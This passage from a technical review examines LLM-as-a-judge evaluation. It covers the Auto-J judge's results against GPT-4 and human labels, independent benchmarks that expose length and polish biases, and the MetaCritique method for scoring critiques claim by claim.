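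The authors then compared each rater's scores with GPT-4's marks on all 1,993 answers that any rater had chosen. Auto-J had the highest Pearson correlation, 0.57, followed by WizardLM-13B with 0.41 and the Open-Assistant model with 0.36. ChatGPT's was only 0.06. In a linear fit, Auto-J's ratings would account for about a third of the variation in GPT-4's marks (0.57 squared is 0.32). The test was demanding because some rater had considered each answer the best available, and removing obviously bad answers usually lowers a correlation.

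### What the written critique contributed

Auto-J writes its reasons before its verdict, so the reasons could in principle help it decide. To test this, the researchers trained a second model on the same pairs and verdicts, without the explanations. It agreed with people on 55.0% of test pairs, compared with 54.8% for Auto-J and 54.5% for an ordinary reward model they also trained. Each of these differences amounts to a few pairs, well within the margin of error.

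Li and colleagues conclude that Auto-J explains its verdicts without losing accuracy, but the same results show no improvement in accuracy. A user who needs only the verdict could do as well with a simpler model that writes far less text.

Ready-made reward models also came close to Auto-J. The conference paper reports that Auto-J beat the best open alternative, the general chatbot LLaMA-2-70B-chat, by 8.9 points in the pairwise test. The repository adds four reward models by other developers, which score between 51.1% and 54.3%. Auto-J leads the best of them, Moss-RM, by less than one point. The comparison slightly favors the reward models because Auto-J's developers tuned the threshold below which a difference in scores counts as a tie, apparently on the test pairs themselves. Reward models also rate each answer separately, so swapping the answers can't change their verdicts and they lose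 no points under the consistency rule.

Auto-J's ratings had a correlation of 0.57 with GPT-4's, against 0.39 for a reward model the researchers had trained themselves. They see this as an advantage for Auto-J and add that it had not been directly optimized to produce scores. But Auto-J's training data included 960 ratings by GPT-4, while the reward model had learned only from pairs of answers. Auto-J may have matched GPT-4's ratings better because it had seen examples of them. In best-of-32 selection, where the reward model only had to rank the answers, the reward model did slightly better than Auto-J with LLaMA-2 (8.42 to 8.34) and slightly worse with Vicuna (7.94 to 7.97).

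Another experiment tested whether Auto-J had merely memorized its training scenarios. Retraining it without the language-processing group lowered its agreement with people on that group from 57.6% to 54.9%. Holding out one scenario from each of the eight groups lowered agreement on those eight scenarios from 56.8% to 55.7%. Other researchers put its ability to judge unfamiliar material to a harder test, using other datasets.

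### Ranking 53 models

Auto-J ranked open models in nearly the same order as GPT-4 did on AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard of models that had all answered the same questions. GPT-4 had ranked the models by how often their answers beat those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Li and colleagues had Auto-J rate the answers of all 53 open models on the leaderboard, then ranked the models by average rating. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.97, and both had the same three models at the top and the same one at the bottom.

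Auto-J's correlation is 0.57 on single answers but 0.97 on whole models because averaging removes much of the error. If a judge prefers the better of two models on only 60% of questions, it is often wrong on a single question. Over 400 questions, however, the chance that the better model wins fewer than half is below one in ten thousand, assuming the errors are independent.

The wide differences in quality between the models also made agreement easier. Their win rates under GPT-4 ran from 22% to 96%, and almost any competent judge can tell the best from the worst across that range. Among GPT-4's ten highest-ranked models, where a developer would most need fine distinctions, the Spearman correlation falls to about 0.71. The largest changes in rank came further down, where one model rose seven places and another fell seven. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real workplace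 sessions, describes a similar pattern among newer judges. Capable judges kept the strong systems near the top and the weak ones near the bottom, but disagreed most about the middle.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that always point the same way. If a judge favors long answers, adding questions only makes the wordier model's win look more certain. Han and Kim measured the effect by comparing five judges' rankings of nine systems with the ranking from human votes. On single pairs, all five agreed only weakly with the voters, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the systems almost as people did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. GPT-6 Luna reached only 0.17, and on 16 of 23 pairs of systems it did not settle on the human preference at any sample size they tried.

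Most model judges may be unreliable on some subjects. In marketing, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that model judges' rankings usually had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 or less with human panels' rankings, and that changing the judge often changed the order of the models. A good result on one leaderboard therefore does not guarantee a good result on another, and Auto-J's correlation of 0.97 was with GPT-4's ranking, not a human one.

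Auto-J's ranking may be biased towards the LLaMA-2 chat models. It placed LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the model it was built from, seven places higher than GPT-4 did, and the 7-billion-parameter version six places higher. The 70-billion-parameter version was second on both lists, so it could have risen only one place. Han and Kim found that three of their five judges favoured systems from their own provider, and Auto-J may similarly have favoured answers written in the style of its base model. Three models are too few to show that it did, and GPT-4 may equally have ranked the smaller LLaMA models too low.

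### When the teacher marks the test

GPT-4, Auto-J's teacher, also marked the answers in the best-of-N test and produced the leaderboard ranking. If GPT-4 tended to overrate answers with headings and bullet points, Auto-J would learn the same habit, and a test marked by GPT-4 would count the shared error as a success. A judge that ignored the formatting and agreed with people would lose marks. Such tests measure how closely Auto-J's judgments match GPT-4's, so they cannot detect errors the two models share.

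Auto-J's correlations of 0.57 and 0.97 with GPT-4's marks cannot be converted into rates of agreement with people. A perfect copy of GPT-4 would have a correlation of 1 with those marks, but it would agree with people on 62.3% of pairs in the pairwise test.

Resembling GPT-4 was still a reasonable goal in 2023, since a free model that produced a similar ranking could save teams money whether or not GPT-4 was right. The 0.97 figure is strong evidence that Auto-J's ranking resembled GPT-4's, but the paper offers no direct evidence that Auto-J's ratings reflect what people value, because no person rated the answers.

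The results with human labels are more modest. Auto-J agreed with people far more often than the model it started from, but less often than GPT-4. People preferred its critiques to those of the five weaker models and found them roughly as good as GPT-4's. But they chose between whole critiques and did not mark each statement as true or false, so a critique containing a false complaint, like the critique of the salmon recipe, could still have won.

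## How fine-tuned judges fared in independent tests

Outside researchers who repeated GAIR's pairwise test got almost the same result for Auto-J. GAIR had reported 55.0% agreement with people. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) measured 53.6% in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, and Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured 54.6% in *Praetor*. However, these runs all used questions that GAIR had chosen.

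Auto-J sometimes did much worse on other groups' tests because some used a format it had never learned, some paired an attractive wrong answer with a plain right one, and some contained problems that were too hard for it.

### Unfamiliar tests and formats

Huang and colleagues, most of them at the Harbin Institute of Technology, ran four open judges on one another's test sets. Besides Auto-J and PandaLM, they used JudgeLM, which scores each of two answers, and Prometheus, which rates one answer at a time. In the table, the "home judge" is the one whose developers built the test.

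| Test set | Auto-J | Home judge | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (accuracy) | 77.8% | 82.4% | 72.6% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM (accuracy) | 72.2% | 69.0% | 64.4% | 75.8% |
| Prometheus (Pearson correlation) | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning turns a general model into a narrow classifier, which does well only on material like its training data. Prometheus fits this description best. It chose correctly in only 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs, and in 54.2% when the researchers had it rate each answer separately and compared the ratings.

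Auto-J fits this pattern less well. It was more accurate than PandaLM on PandaLM's own human-labeled test, and it beat GPT-3.5 on both pairwise sets. It probably helped that Auto-J was trained both to compare answers and to rate them. It had another advantage on JudgeLM's test because the labels came from GPT-4, its own teacher model.

Auto-J's accuracy dropped when the task changed. On MT-Bench, which contains multi-turn conversations, Auto-J reached 51.7% and GPT-4 66.9%. Auto-J's low score is unsurprising because GAIR had kept only the first turn of each training conversation. Auto-J did little better on HaluEval, which tests whether a judge can spot made-up facts. It was right on 58.3% of the question-answering items, 63.1% of the dialogues and 53.1% of the summaries, while GPT-4 scored between 72% and 84.5%. The independent researchers had searched for the rating threshold that best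 separated true from false, which should have raised Auto-J's scores.

A mismatch in rating scales caused a smaller problem. Leng and colleagues, who developed a rival judge called Praetor, used benchmarks with five-point scales, but Auto-J rates only on a ten-point scale. On one benchmark, FLASK, Auto-J's ratings differed from the reference ratings by 1.13 points on average, compared with 0.85 for Praetor.

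Two of Huang and colleagues' arguments are weaker than they look. They claim that Auto-J had lost the ability to follow new instructions, and their evidence is that its scores hardly changed when they rewrote its prompt for a particular quality, such as factual accuracy. That was true in four of the five comparisons, but in the fifth, on a safety test called SALAD-Bench, the rewritten prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%. They also found that adding worked examples to the prompt lowered Auto-J's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 72.2% to 68.4%, but the same change lowered GPT-4's accuracy more, from 75.8% to 64.9%.

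The researchers' best evidence that fine-tuned judges act as classifiers comes from judges they trained themselves. On each of the four training sets, they fine-tuned one copy of a model to write its verdict as text and another to output only a label. On Auto-J's test, the text-writing judge agreed with people on 47.6% of pairs and the label-only judge on 46.8%. GAIR had similarly found that written explanations added nothing to Auto-J's accuracy. Fine-tuned judges seem to learn which features of an answer tend to go with a good verdict, and this shortcut fails on tests designed so that those features favor the worse answer.

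### Polish and length

One such test, LLMBar, consists of pairs of answers in which one follows the user's instruction and the other doesn't. The pairs in its "natural" set come from existing collections of human preferences. In its four adversarial sets, the wrong answer usually looks better. Some of these pairs combine a weaker model's plain answer to the real instruction with a stronger model's polished answer to a slightly different instruction. If the user asks for reasons to walk to work, for example, the wrong answer might be a well-written essay on cycling.

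Huang and colleagues ran Auto-J on LLMBar, and so did Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, a paper from the Korean games company NCSOFT. Their figures are close:

| LLMBar set | Auto-J (Huang) | Auto-J (Park) | GPT-4 (Huang) | GPT-4o (Park) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70.0% | 71.0% | 93.5% | 96.5% |
| Neighbor | 20.9% | 22.4% | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| GPTInst | 21.7% | 20.7% | 76.6% | 86.4% |
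| GPTOut | 46.8% | 47.9% | 76.6% | 74.5% |
| Manual | 23.9% | 18.5% | 75.0% | 76.1% |

On three of the four adversarial sets, Auto-J was right about a fifth of the time. Random picks would be right half the time, so Auto-J was favoring the wrong answer. Position bias can't explain this, because Park and colleagues counted the verdicts in both orders separately, so a judge that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%.

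Huang and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from language modelling, since a model trained to write fluent, wordy text may also reward it. Park and colleagues' figures give some support to the idea that fine-tuning is not the cause. GPT-3.5, without fine-tuning as a judge, averaged only 31.0% on the adversarial sets, little better than Auto-J's 27.4%. Meta's LLaMA-3-8B averaged 44.8% before training as a judge and 63.7% after training on 268,000 human preferences and ratings. Fine-tuning can therefore reduce the problem with enough suitable examples, and Auto-J was trained on fewer than 4,400.

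Park and colleagues wrote EvalBiasBench to examine more closely which surface features mislead judges. Its 80 pairs of answers cover six biases, including a preference for longer answers and concreteness bias, which is a preference for figures, technical terms and citations of authority, whether or not they are right. Auto-J chose the correct answer in 37.5% of all pairs and 11.8% of those testing length bias, compared with 86.9% and 91.2% for GPT-4o.

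Auto-J is probably less weak than these numbers suggest. The biases were identified by studying the mistakes of six judges, including Auto-J, and the test reuses some of the same examples. It also has only eighty pairs across six biases, which leaves few for each. But Auto-J also did poorly on LLMBar, which was designed without using it. Some judges' verdicts can even be changed by adding text that has no content.

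As a remedy, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 3 write 8,504 attractive but wrong answers, paired each with a correct answer, and added the pairs to the 268,000 human preferences and ratings. The judge trained on the combined data did better than the one trained without the extra pairs in every category they measured. A judge can therefore learn not to favor polished answers if its training data contains enough polished mistakes. GAIR's data probably contained few, since the human voters who supplied most of the labels may favor polish too.

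### Problems the judge cannot solve

A judge without these biases would still need to know which answer is right. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability with 350 pairs of answers, each containing one objectively correct answer and one incorrect one. Of these pairs, 154 cover college-level knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 programming.

The researchers had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Because the same model wrote both, the two answers are similar in style, and on average they differ in length by about one token in 560, so a judge gains little by preferring the longer or smoother one. The researchers also removed answers that an automatic checker had marked wrong only because of their formatting.

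Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders. It got a pair right if it chose the correct answer both times, or chose it once and declared a tie the other time.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-J | 40.3% | 29.6% | 44.6% | 28.6% | 36.6% |
| Skywork critic, 8B | 51.3% | 54.1% | 73.2% | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
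| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

Auto-J's 36.6% is much worse than the 50% that Tan and colleagues give for random guessing, but that baseline suits a judge that guesses once and keeps the same answer when the order is swapped. A judge that guessed again after the swap would pick the correct answer both times in only 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5), well below Auto-J's score.

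Auto-J's main problem was inconsistency. It gave conflicting verdicts on 43.7% of the pairs. Leng and colleagues, who ran the same benchmark, found that its verdict stayed the same when the answers were swapped in 57.7% of pairs, and was both consistent and correct in 36.1%. When Auto-J was consistent, it was therefore right about 63% of the time. Without the consistency rule, its accuracy on a single reading would be at most about 57%. It had a slight ability to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but the order of the answers often decided its verdict. On GAIR's own test, Auto-J had been consistent in 83.4% of pairs.

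Auto-J firmly preferred the wrong answer on LLMBar, but here it had hardly any preference. Training on more examples of wrong answers that look good may correct the first problem, but it won't fix the second, because it won't teach a model to solve competition mathematics.

Tan and colleagues tested whether checking a solution is easier than finding one. They had four models solve the benchmark's questions and compared the results with the same models' scores as judges. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro was clearly better at judging, solving 40.3% of the questions and scoring 47.1% as a judge. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and scored 56.6% as a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and scored 64.3%, and Llama 3.1 405B solved 57.7% and scored 56.9%.

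Those totals combine subjects with very different results. In mathematics, all four models did better as judges than as solvers, and GPT-4o scored 75.0% as a judge and 58.9% as a solver. In programming, all four did worse as judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88.1% of the programming problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly. The paper infers that errors in mathematics are easier to spot than errors in code. A model's ability to solve problems therefore does not strictly limit its ability to judge them, or guarantee that it will judge them well. The two scores also measure different tasks, since a solver must produce an answer while a judge picks one of two, and must do so twice.

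The choice of questions also affects the scores. The benchmark includes only questions that GPT-4o had struggled with, which makes it unusually hard for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge on this set, but only 44.8% on a second set built from its own answers. A model may find its own mistakes particularly hard to detect, which would be a problem for any scheme in which a model checks its own work. However, GPT-4o did slightly worse on the pairs built from Claude's answers than on those built from its own.

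Nobody measured how many of the questions Auto-J's base model, LLaMA-2-13B-chat, could solve, so part of Auto-J's poor result may have other causes. But better base models did help. The Skywork critic's base model, Llama 3.1 8B, is smaller than Auto-J's but newer. It scored 40.9% as a judge without further training, already above Auto-J, and 53.4% after fine-tuning.

### Judges that reason before the verdict

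The two highest scores in the table belong to general models trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini lets users set its reasoning effort, so the effect of reasoning can be measured within one model. It scored 70.6% at low effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. Three quarters of the gain came from reasoning and coding questions. On reasoning questions, where thinking longer can uncover a flaw in an argument, the score rose from 69.4% to 89.8%. Thinking longer can't supply a fact the model never learned, and the score on knowledge questions rose only from 63.0% to 67.5%.

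Auto-J also writes its reasons before its verdict, but it learned to do so by reproducing GPT-4's judgments token by token. This training reinforced any GPT-4 mistakes that got past the filter and penalized sounder arguments that were worded differently. It rewards text that resembles a careful judgment, whether or not the reasoning influences the verdict.

Reinforcement learning replaces the model judgment with a test of the outcome. The developer needs pairs of answers and a label for the better one in each pair. The model writes its own reasoning and a verdict, a program compares the verdict with the label, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In the sum about John's roommates again, suppose one answer is 15 and the other is 25. Attempts in which the model works out 2 × 10 + 5 will pick the right answer more often than attempts in which it comments on the layout, so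 training on many such sums should lead it to calculate more often. The model doesn't need a teacher to demonstrate this, and it can in principle become a better judge than any model that could have taught it. Xu and colleagues' small judge, which outperformed GPT-4o, was trained this way.

The reward is imprecise, however, because it depends only on the verdict. With two candidates, a judge that guesses at random earns it half the time, even if its argument is worthless. A developer can cut that to a quarter by requiring the right verdict in both orders, but a judge can still earn the reward with a critique that contains false statements.

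Recent models have made JudgeBench look much easier. *JudgeProfile* (September 2026), a paper on subjectivity in model judges, gives each judge two scores on it. Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 93.5% and 80.5%, and Qwen 3.6-27B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, has 90.9% and 87.0%. The lowest of seven recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 71.4% and 66.9%. These percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs out of the 154 in the knowledge category, but not out of the full 350, so they seem to cover only that category and shouldn't be compared with the overall scores in the table. Auto-J had 40.3% in the knowledge category and o3-mini had 67.5%. If that is the right comparison, six of the seven models beat o3-mini even on the lower of their two scores. The benchmark has been public since 2024, though, and some of the newer models may have been trained on its questions.

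Models have become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones since Auto-J, but those that score high on JudgeBench can still do poorly at other kinds of judging. On Arena-Expert, another test in the same paper, the same seven models scored between 59.0% and 66.4%. Kimi-K3, which had the highest single score on JudgeBench, scored 59.0% and 62.4% on Arena-Expert.

### Judging well and answering well

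*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) examined whether models that judge well also answer well. If they do, a developer could rank chatbots by their judgment alone, without paying anyone to grade their replies. The second author, Pengfei Liu, heads GAIR, and his two co-authors are at Yale.

They define the consistency between the two abilities as

c = C(R⁽ᵍ⁾, R⁽ᵉ⁾)

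where R⁽ᵍ⁾ ranks a set of models by the quality of their answers, R⁽ᵉ⁾ ranks the same models by the quality of their judgments, and C is a correlation such as Spearman's. Both rankings need a standard, and GPT-4o provided it. The authors had 15 models answer the questions in two public test sets, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. GPT-4o compared each answer with one by an older GPT-4, which gave the first ranking. The 15 models then judged the same pairs of answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o's choices gave the second.

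The two rankings had a correlation of 0.84 on AlpacaEval and 0.97 on Arena-Hard, whose questions are more technical. These figures exclude the pairs on which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped, which made up more than half of the data. With all pairs included, the correlations were 0.74 and 0.79. They were usually much lower when weaker models replaced GPT-4o.

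GPT-4o's double role is the obvious weakness. A model with preferences similar to GPT-4o's would write answers that GPT-4o rates highly and also make the same choices as GPT-4o, so it would rank high on both lists even if those preferences were poor. The paper notes a related effect. When GPT-4o set the standard, an earlier version of GPT-4o came second among 23 models, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet set it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first.

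Another of their results avoids the problem by using human preferences as the standard on both sides. They scored the 23 models on how well their judgments matched clear human preferences in the HelpSteer3 dataset, then compared this ranking with the models' places on Chatbot Arena. The correlation was still 0.81. Their own benchmark, AlignEval, uses the judgments of GPT-4o or Claude as its answer key and reached 0.86 or 0.89. A simple test of whether models obey formatting instructions reached 0.92, and combining it with AlignEval gave 0.95.

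Good judges tend to be good at answering, at least among general-purpose models that differ widely in ability, from Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters to Gemini 2.0 Flash. But Liu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model as a judge could raise its place on AlignEval without improving its answers. Such training raised the Skywork critic's score on JudgeBench by over 12 points, and there is no reason to think that it also made the model a better chatbot. Similarly, a high score for Auto-J as a judge would be weak evidence that it can write a good email.

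### The case for small open judges

Huang and colleagues end their critique with a use for the judges they criticise. Their method, CascadedEval, lets a small judge decide the cases it is sure about and sends the rest to GPT-4. To measure how sure it is, they compute the average entropy of its output:

H = −(1/T) × Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

Here T is the number of tokens in the judgment and pₜ(v) is the probability the judge assigns to token v at step t. If most of the probability falls on a few tokens, H is low and the judge is confident. The researchers subtract the base model's H to isolate the confidence gained in judge training.

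The measure works reasonably well. On the half of PandaLM's test where Auto-J was most confident by this measure, it was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 71.5% on a random half. When GPT-4 judged the half of each test where Auto-J was less confident, the average score over four tests rose from 69.1% for Auto-J alone to 77.2%. GPT-4 alone scored 78.9% at twice the price, so a team that grades many thousands of answers could reasonably accept the loss of 1.7 points.

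An even cheaper judge may be enough for ranking whole models. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had models mark nine other models' answers to 400 trivia questions, with the correct answers supplied. Mistral 7B, a small open model, agreed with people far less often than people agreed with one another. On Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, it scored 0.66 and people scored 0.96. Yet it ranked the nine models in almost the same order as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98, about as good as GPT-4 Turbo's. A program that only searched each response for the correct answer reached 0.99. The nine models were fairly easy to rank because they ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, and few real tasks come with an answer key. The finding is useful mainly as a warning against paying for a strong judge when a crude one is enough.

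The reproducibility argument for open judges has held up better than Auto-J's scores. Liu and colleagues chose mostly open models, partly for reproducibility and partly because each model had to process about 80 million tokens. Tan and colleagues set every judge to choose the most probable token at each step so that others could repeat the run. They could not be sure that OpenAI's interface applied this setting to the o1 models, and Google's commercial judging service gave them almost no control over such settings.

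Open judges are also easier to find fault with, and many of the unfavorable findings about Auto-J were possible because GAIR published its weights. Outsiders could run the exact model on JudgeBench and find that, in 700 verdicts, it chose the second answer 378 times and the first 289 times. CascadedEval needs token probabilities, which anyone with the weights can compute.

Leng and colleagues later adopted GAIR's practice of training on every pair in both orders for their own judge, Praetor. Without it, Praetor's consistency fell from 82.2% to 74.1%. Praetor has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 947,000 judgments, over 200 times as many as Auto-J. In its developers' own tests, it scored 49.1% on JudgeBench, about level with GPT-4o mini at 48.6% and 13 points above Auto-J. They also found that its critiques helped other models improve their answers least in coding, mathematics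 and reasoning, and were misleading on some complex questions.

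## MetaCritique: scoring a critique claim by claim

MetaCritique, Sun and colleagues' method for scoring critiques, splits a critique into single claims. It counts how many of those claims are true and how many points the critique covers from a reference critique, which serves as the ideal.

### The three steps

GPT-4 first writes a reference answer to the question and a reference critique of the answer under review, with criticisms and suggestions. The prompt for the critique includes the question and the answer under review but not the reference answer, so the two references may disagree.

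In the second step, GPT-4 splits both the critique under review and the reference critique into Atomic Information Units (AIUs). An AIU is the smallest statement that conveys a piece of information by itself. The researchers count AIUs because nobody can directly measure how much information a critique carries. Their prompts call AIUs "claims" to avoid confusing the model. One example in the prompt is a critique of an answer that recommends dusting bread with flour to sweeten it. The critique yields four claims: the answer defies the common-sense fact that flour is not sweet, flour would not sweeten the bread, the right choice is powdered sugar, and sugar is sweet.

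In the third step, GPT-4 writes out its reasons and then makes a yes-or-no decision about each claim, so a reader can look up why a claim failed. To check a claim from the critique being scored, GPT-4 receives the question, the original answer and the reference answer, then decides whether the claim is true. The prompt describes the question as always correct and the reference answer as more reliable than the original answer, though not free of flaws. To check coverage, GPT-4 receives the critique being scored and one claim from the reference critique, then decides whether the critique states or implies that claim. It isn't given the question for this check, so it takes the reference critique's claims as given.

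### Precision, recall and F1

These decisions produce three scores:

precision = true claims in the critique ÷ all claims in the critique

recall = reference claims that the critique states or implies ÷ all reference claims

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A critique with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55. A critic therefore can't get a high score by making one safe remark or by listing every possible complaint.

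Suppose a newspaper reports that a town will close its bridge for six weeks from 1 May. The repairs will cost £2 million, shopkeepers object, buses will take another route and a ferry will run free of charge. A model summarizes the report as "The town will close its bridge for six months." A critique of this summary makes five claims:

| Claim in the critique | True? | In the reference critique? |
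|---|---|---|
| The summary gives the wrong length for the closure | Yes | Yes |
| The bridge will close for six weeks | Yes | Yes |
| The summary omits the cost | Yes | Yes |
| The summary omits the shopkeepers' objections | Yes | Yes |
| The repairs will cost £3 million | No | No |

The reference critique contains eight claims. Four are in the table, and the other four are that the summary omits the starting date, the reason for the closure, the buses and the ferry. Precision is 4/5 = 0.80, recall is 4/8 = 0.50, and F1 is 0.8/1.3 = 0.62.

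### A wrong verdict with a middling score

Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with a fill-in-the-blank question. Kevin is more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and the task is to name which one. The right answer is Nick. A model chose Kevin, although its explanation placed Nick in bed with an injury. Vicuna-33B then wrote a critique that called the answer correct and criticized only the justification.

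GPT-4 split this critique into seven claims and marked five as true, for a precision of 0.71. The critique covered two of the five reference claims, for a recall of 0.40. The paper prints the resulting F1 as 10/39, but its formula gives 20/39, or 0.51.

Vicuna's critique told the reader that a wrong answer was right, which is about the worst mistake a critique can make. Yet its score of 0.51 is not far below 0.58, the average for the model-written critiques in the test set when people labelled the claims. The wrong verdict counted as only one false claim out of seven. Three of the five true claims were that the justification was unclear, that it could be improved, and that the model should explain itself more clearly and concisely. If GPT-4 had treated these as one complaint, precision would have been 3/5, or 0.60. One decision about coverage also looks generous. Vicuna's critique received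 credit for covering the reference critique's advice to interpret the question correctly before answering, although it contains no such advice.

The score therefore depends on how finely GPT-4 splits the text. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found the same problem in FActScore, an earlier metric that splits a text into facts and checks each one. Splitting the text differently changes how well supported it appears. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) calls the definition of a single claim contentious and proposes "an indivisible minimal fact" about one individual or the relationship between several. Even under this definition, "the justification is unclear" and "the justification could be improved" could count as two claims. *DecMetrics* (2025) offers measures of how well a text has been split, including one that estimates how likely the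 separate claims, taken together, are to support the original statement.

Students gave GPT-4's splitting of critiques into claims for MetaCritique average scores of 6.57 to 6.79 on a 1-to-7 scale that marks down useless and redundant claims. But the prompt treats "sugar is sweet" as a claim worth checking, so a critic could raise its precision by adding obvious truths. In the bridge example, adding five would raise precision from 0.80 to 0.90, but F1 only from 0.62 to 0.64, because recall would stay the same.

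### The test set and the gold scores

To test MetaCritique, the researchers took 100 questions with flawed answers from the dataset behind Shepherd, the earlier critique model. The questions came from 16 public datasets and covered question answering, reasoning, summarization and entailment (deciding whether one statement follows from another). The researchers left out tasks such as code generation, where a critic needs special tools to find the errors.

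Each answer had one human critique from the Shepherd dataset and two critiques written by models drawn at random from a pool of eight, which included GPT-3.5 and several sizes of LLaMA-2, Vicuna and WizardLM. This makes 300 critiques in all, the same number that *CriticEval* (2024), another benchmark for critics, lists for MetaCritique. The human critiques averaged 3.31 claims, the model-written ones 8.10, and GPT-4's reference critiques 7.02.

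Two postgraduate students then did the third step by hand, and a third student reviewed their work and settled disagreements. The averages imply just over 4,000 decisions. The scores calculated from the students' labels, called gold scores, were the standard in most of the later tests.

The students worked with GPT-4's references and claims, so the quality of both matters. Human raters gave the reference answers an average of 6.51 out of 7 and the reference critiques 6.56. A wrong answer could get at most 3, so with an average of 6.51, up to about one in eight reference answers could be wrong if all the others were perfect. A critique got the top mark if it clearly pointed out the most important errors in a wrong answer and gave very useful suggestions. It didn't have to list every valid point, but recall is calculated as if the reference critique lists them all.

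### How accurately GPT-4 checks a claim

The researchers compared several models' decisions with the students' labels. They also had another student label 100 randomly chosen claims to show how well a person would do. The last row of the table, calculated from the gold labels, shows the score for always giving the more common label in that column.

| Checker | Truth of claims in human critiques | Truth of claims in model critiques | Coverage by human critiques | Coverage by model critiques |
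|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 90.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 88.0% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4 without the reference answer | 86.4% | 81.5% | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.9% | 77.3% | 80.6% | 81.4% |
| Best open model | 79.8% | 72.3% | 74.5% | 74.2% |
| Same answer every time | 87.6% | 71.9% | 51.3% | 53.3% |

GPT-4 did about as well as the student in every column, but the first column is poor evidence of skill. People rarely made false claims in their critiques, so a checker that marked every claim as true would have been right on 290 of 331, compared with 295 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5, all the open models, and GPT-4 without a reference answer got fewer than 290 right. GPT-4 was clearly useful on the claims in model-written critiques, over a quarter of which were false. Its decisions about coverage are the most convincing evidence of skill, since giving the same answer every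 time would be right only about half the time.

Answering the question first thus improved GPT-4's checking. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of how models write and edit text, found that references can matter even more in other kinds of grading. In a task that required writing a whole text, its model judge matched people's preferences on 92% of pairs when it had a high-quality reference text. Without one, it matched them on 56%, little better than chance.

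### Agreement with the gold scores

Sun and colleagues next tested whether MetaCritique's scores rise and fall with the gold F1 scores. They compared it with two simpler methods, in which GPT-4 either rated each critique from 1 to 7 or picked the better of two critiques of the same answer. They also tested a version of MetaCritique in which open WizardLM models did the checking. The middle columns give Pearson correlations with the gold F1. The last column shows how often each method's choice between the two model-written critiques matched the gold F1.

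| Scoring method | Human critiques | Model critiques | Same choice as gold F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCritique, F1 | 0.841 | 0.886 | 77% |
| MetaCritique, precision only | 0.355 | 0.667 | 68% |
| MetaCritique, recall only | 0.844 | 0.831 | 47% |
| MetaCritique with open models, F1 | 0.730 | 0.709 | 69% |
| GPT-4 rates each critique | 0.508 | 0.390 | 33% |
| GPT-4 compares the two critiques | | | 55% |

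MetaCritique and the GPT-4 rating measure different things, so the gap between 0.886 and 0.390 is not a decisive win for MetaCritique. For the rating, GPT-4 is prompted to begin with the critique's verdict on the answer, giving at most 3 if the verdict is wrong and at least 4 if it is right. Vicuna's critique of the Kevin answer should therefore get a 2, near the bottom of the scale, while MetaCritique puts it near the middle. A reader who cares mainly about the verdict may reasonably prefer the rating. Sun and colleagues evidently thought the scale was sensible, because they had people use almost the same one to confirm that GPT-4's reference critiques were good.

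Ties probably explain part of the 33%. Two critiques often receive the same rating on a seven-point scale, so the ratings don't show which is better. Recall scores can also tie, because both critiques are scored against the same seven or so reference claims and may easily cover an equal number. That would explain how recall could have such a high correlation and still match only 47% of the choices.

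The correlation of 0.886 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the gold and automatic scores are produced in almost the same way. Both use GPT-4's reference answers, reference critiques and division of critiques into claims, and both use the same formula. The students replaced GPT-4 only in deciding whether each claim was true or covered. If a reference critique had missed the main fault in an answer, finding it would not have raised either score, and the correlation would have been just as high. The result shows that GPT-4 can label claims much as trained students do and that its mistakes have little effect on the total scores, but not that F1 is a good measure of a critique's quality.

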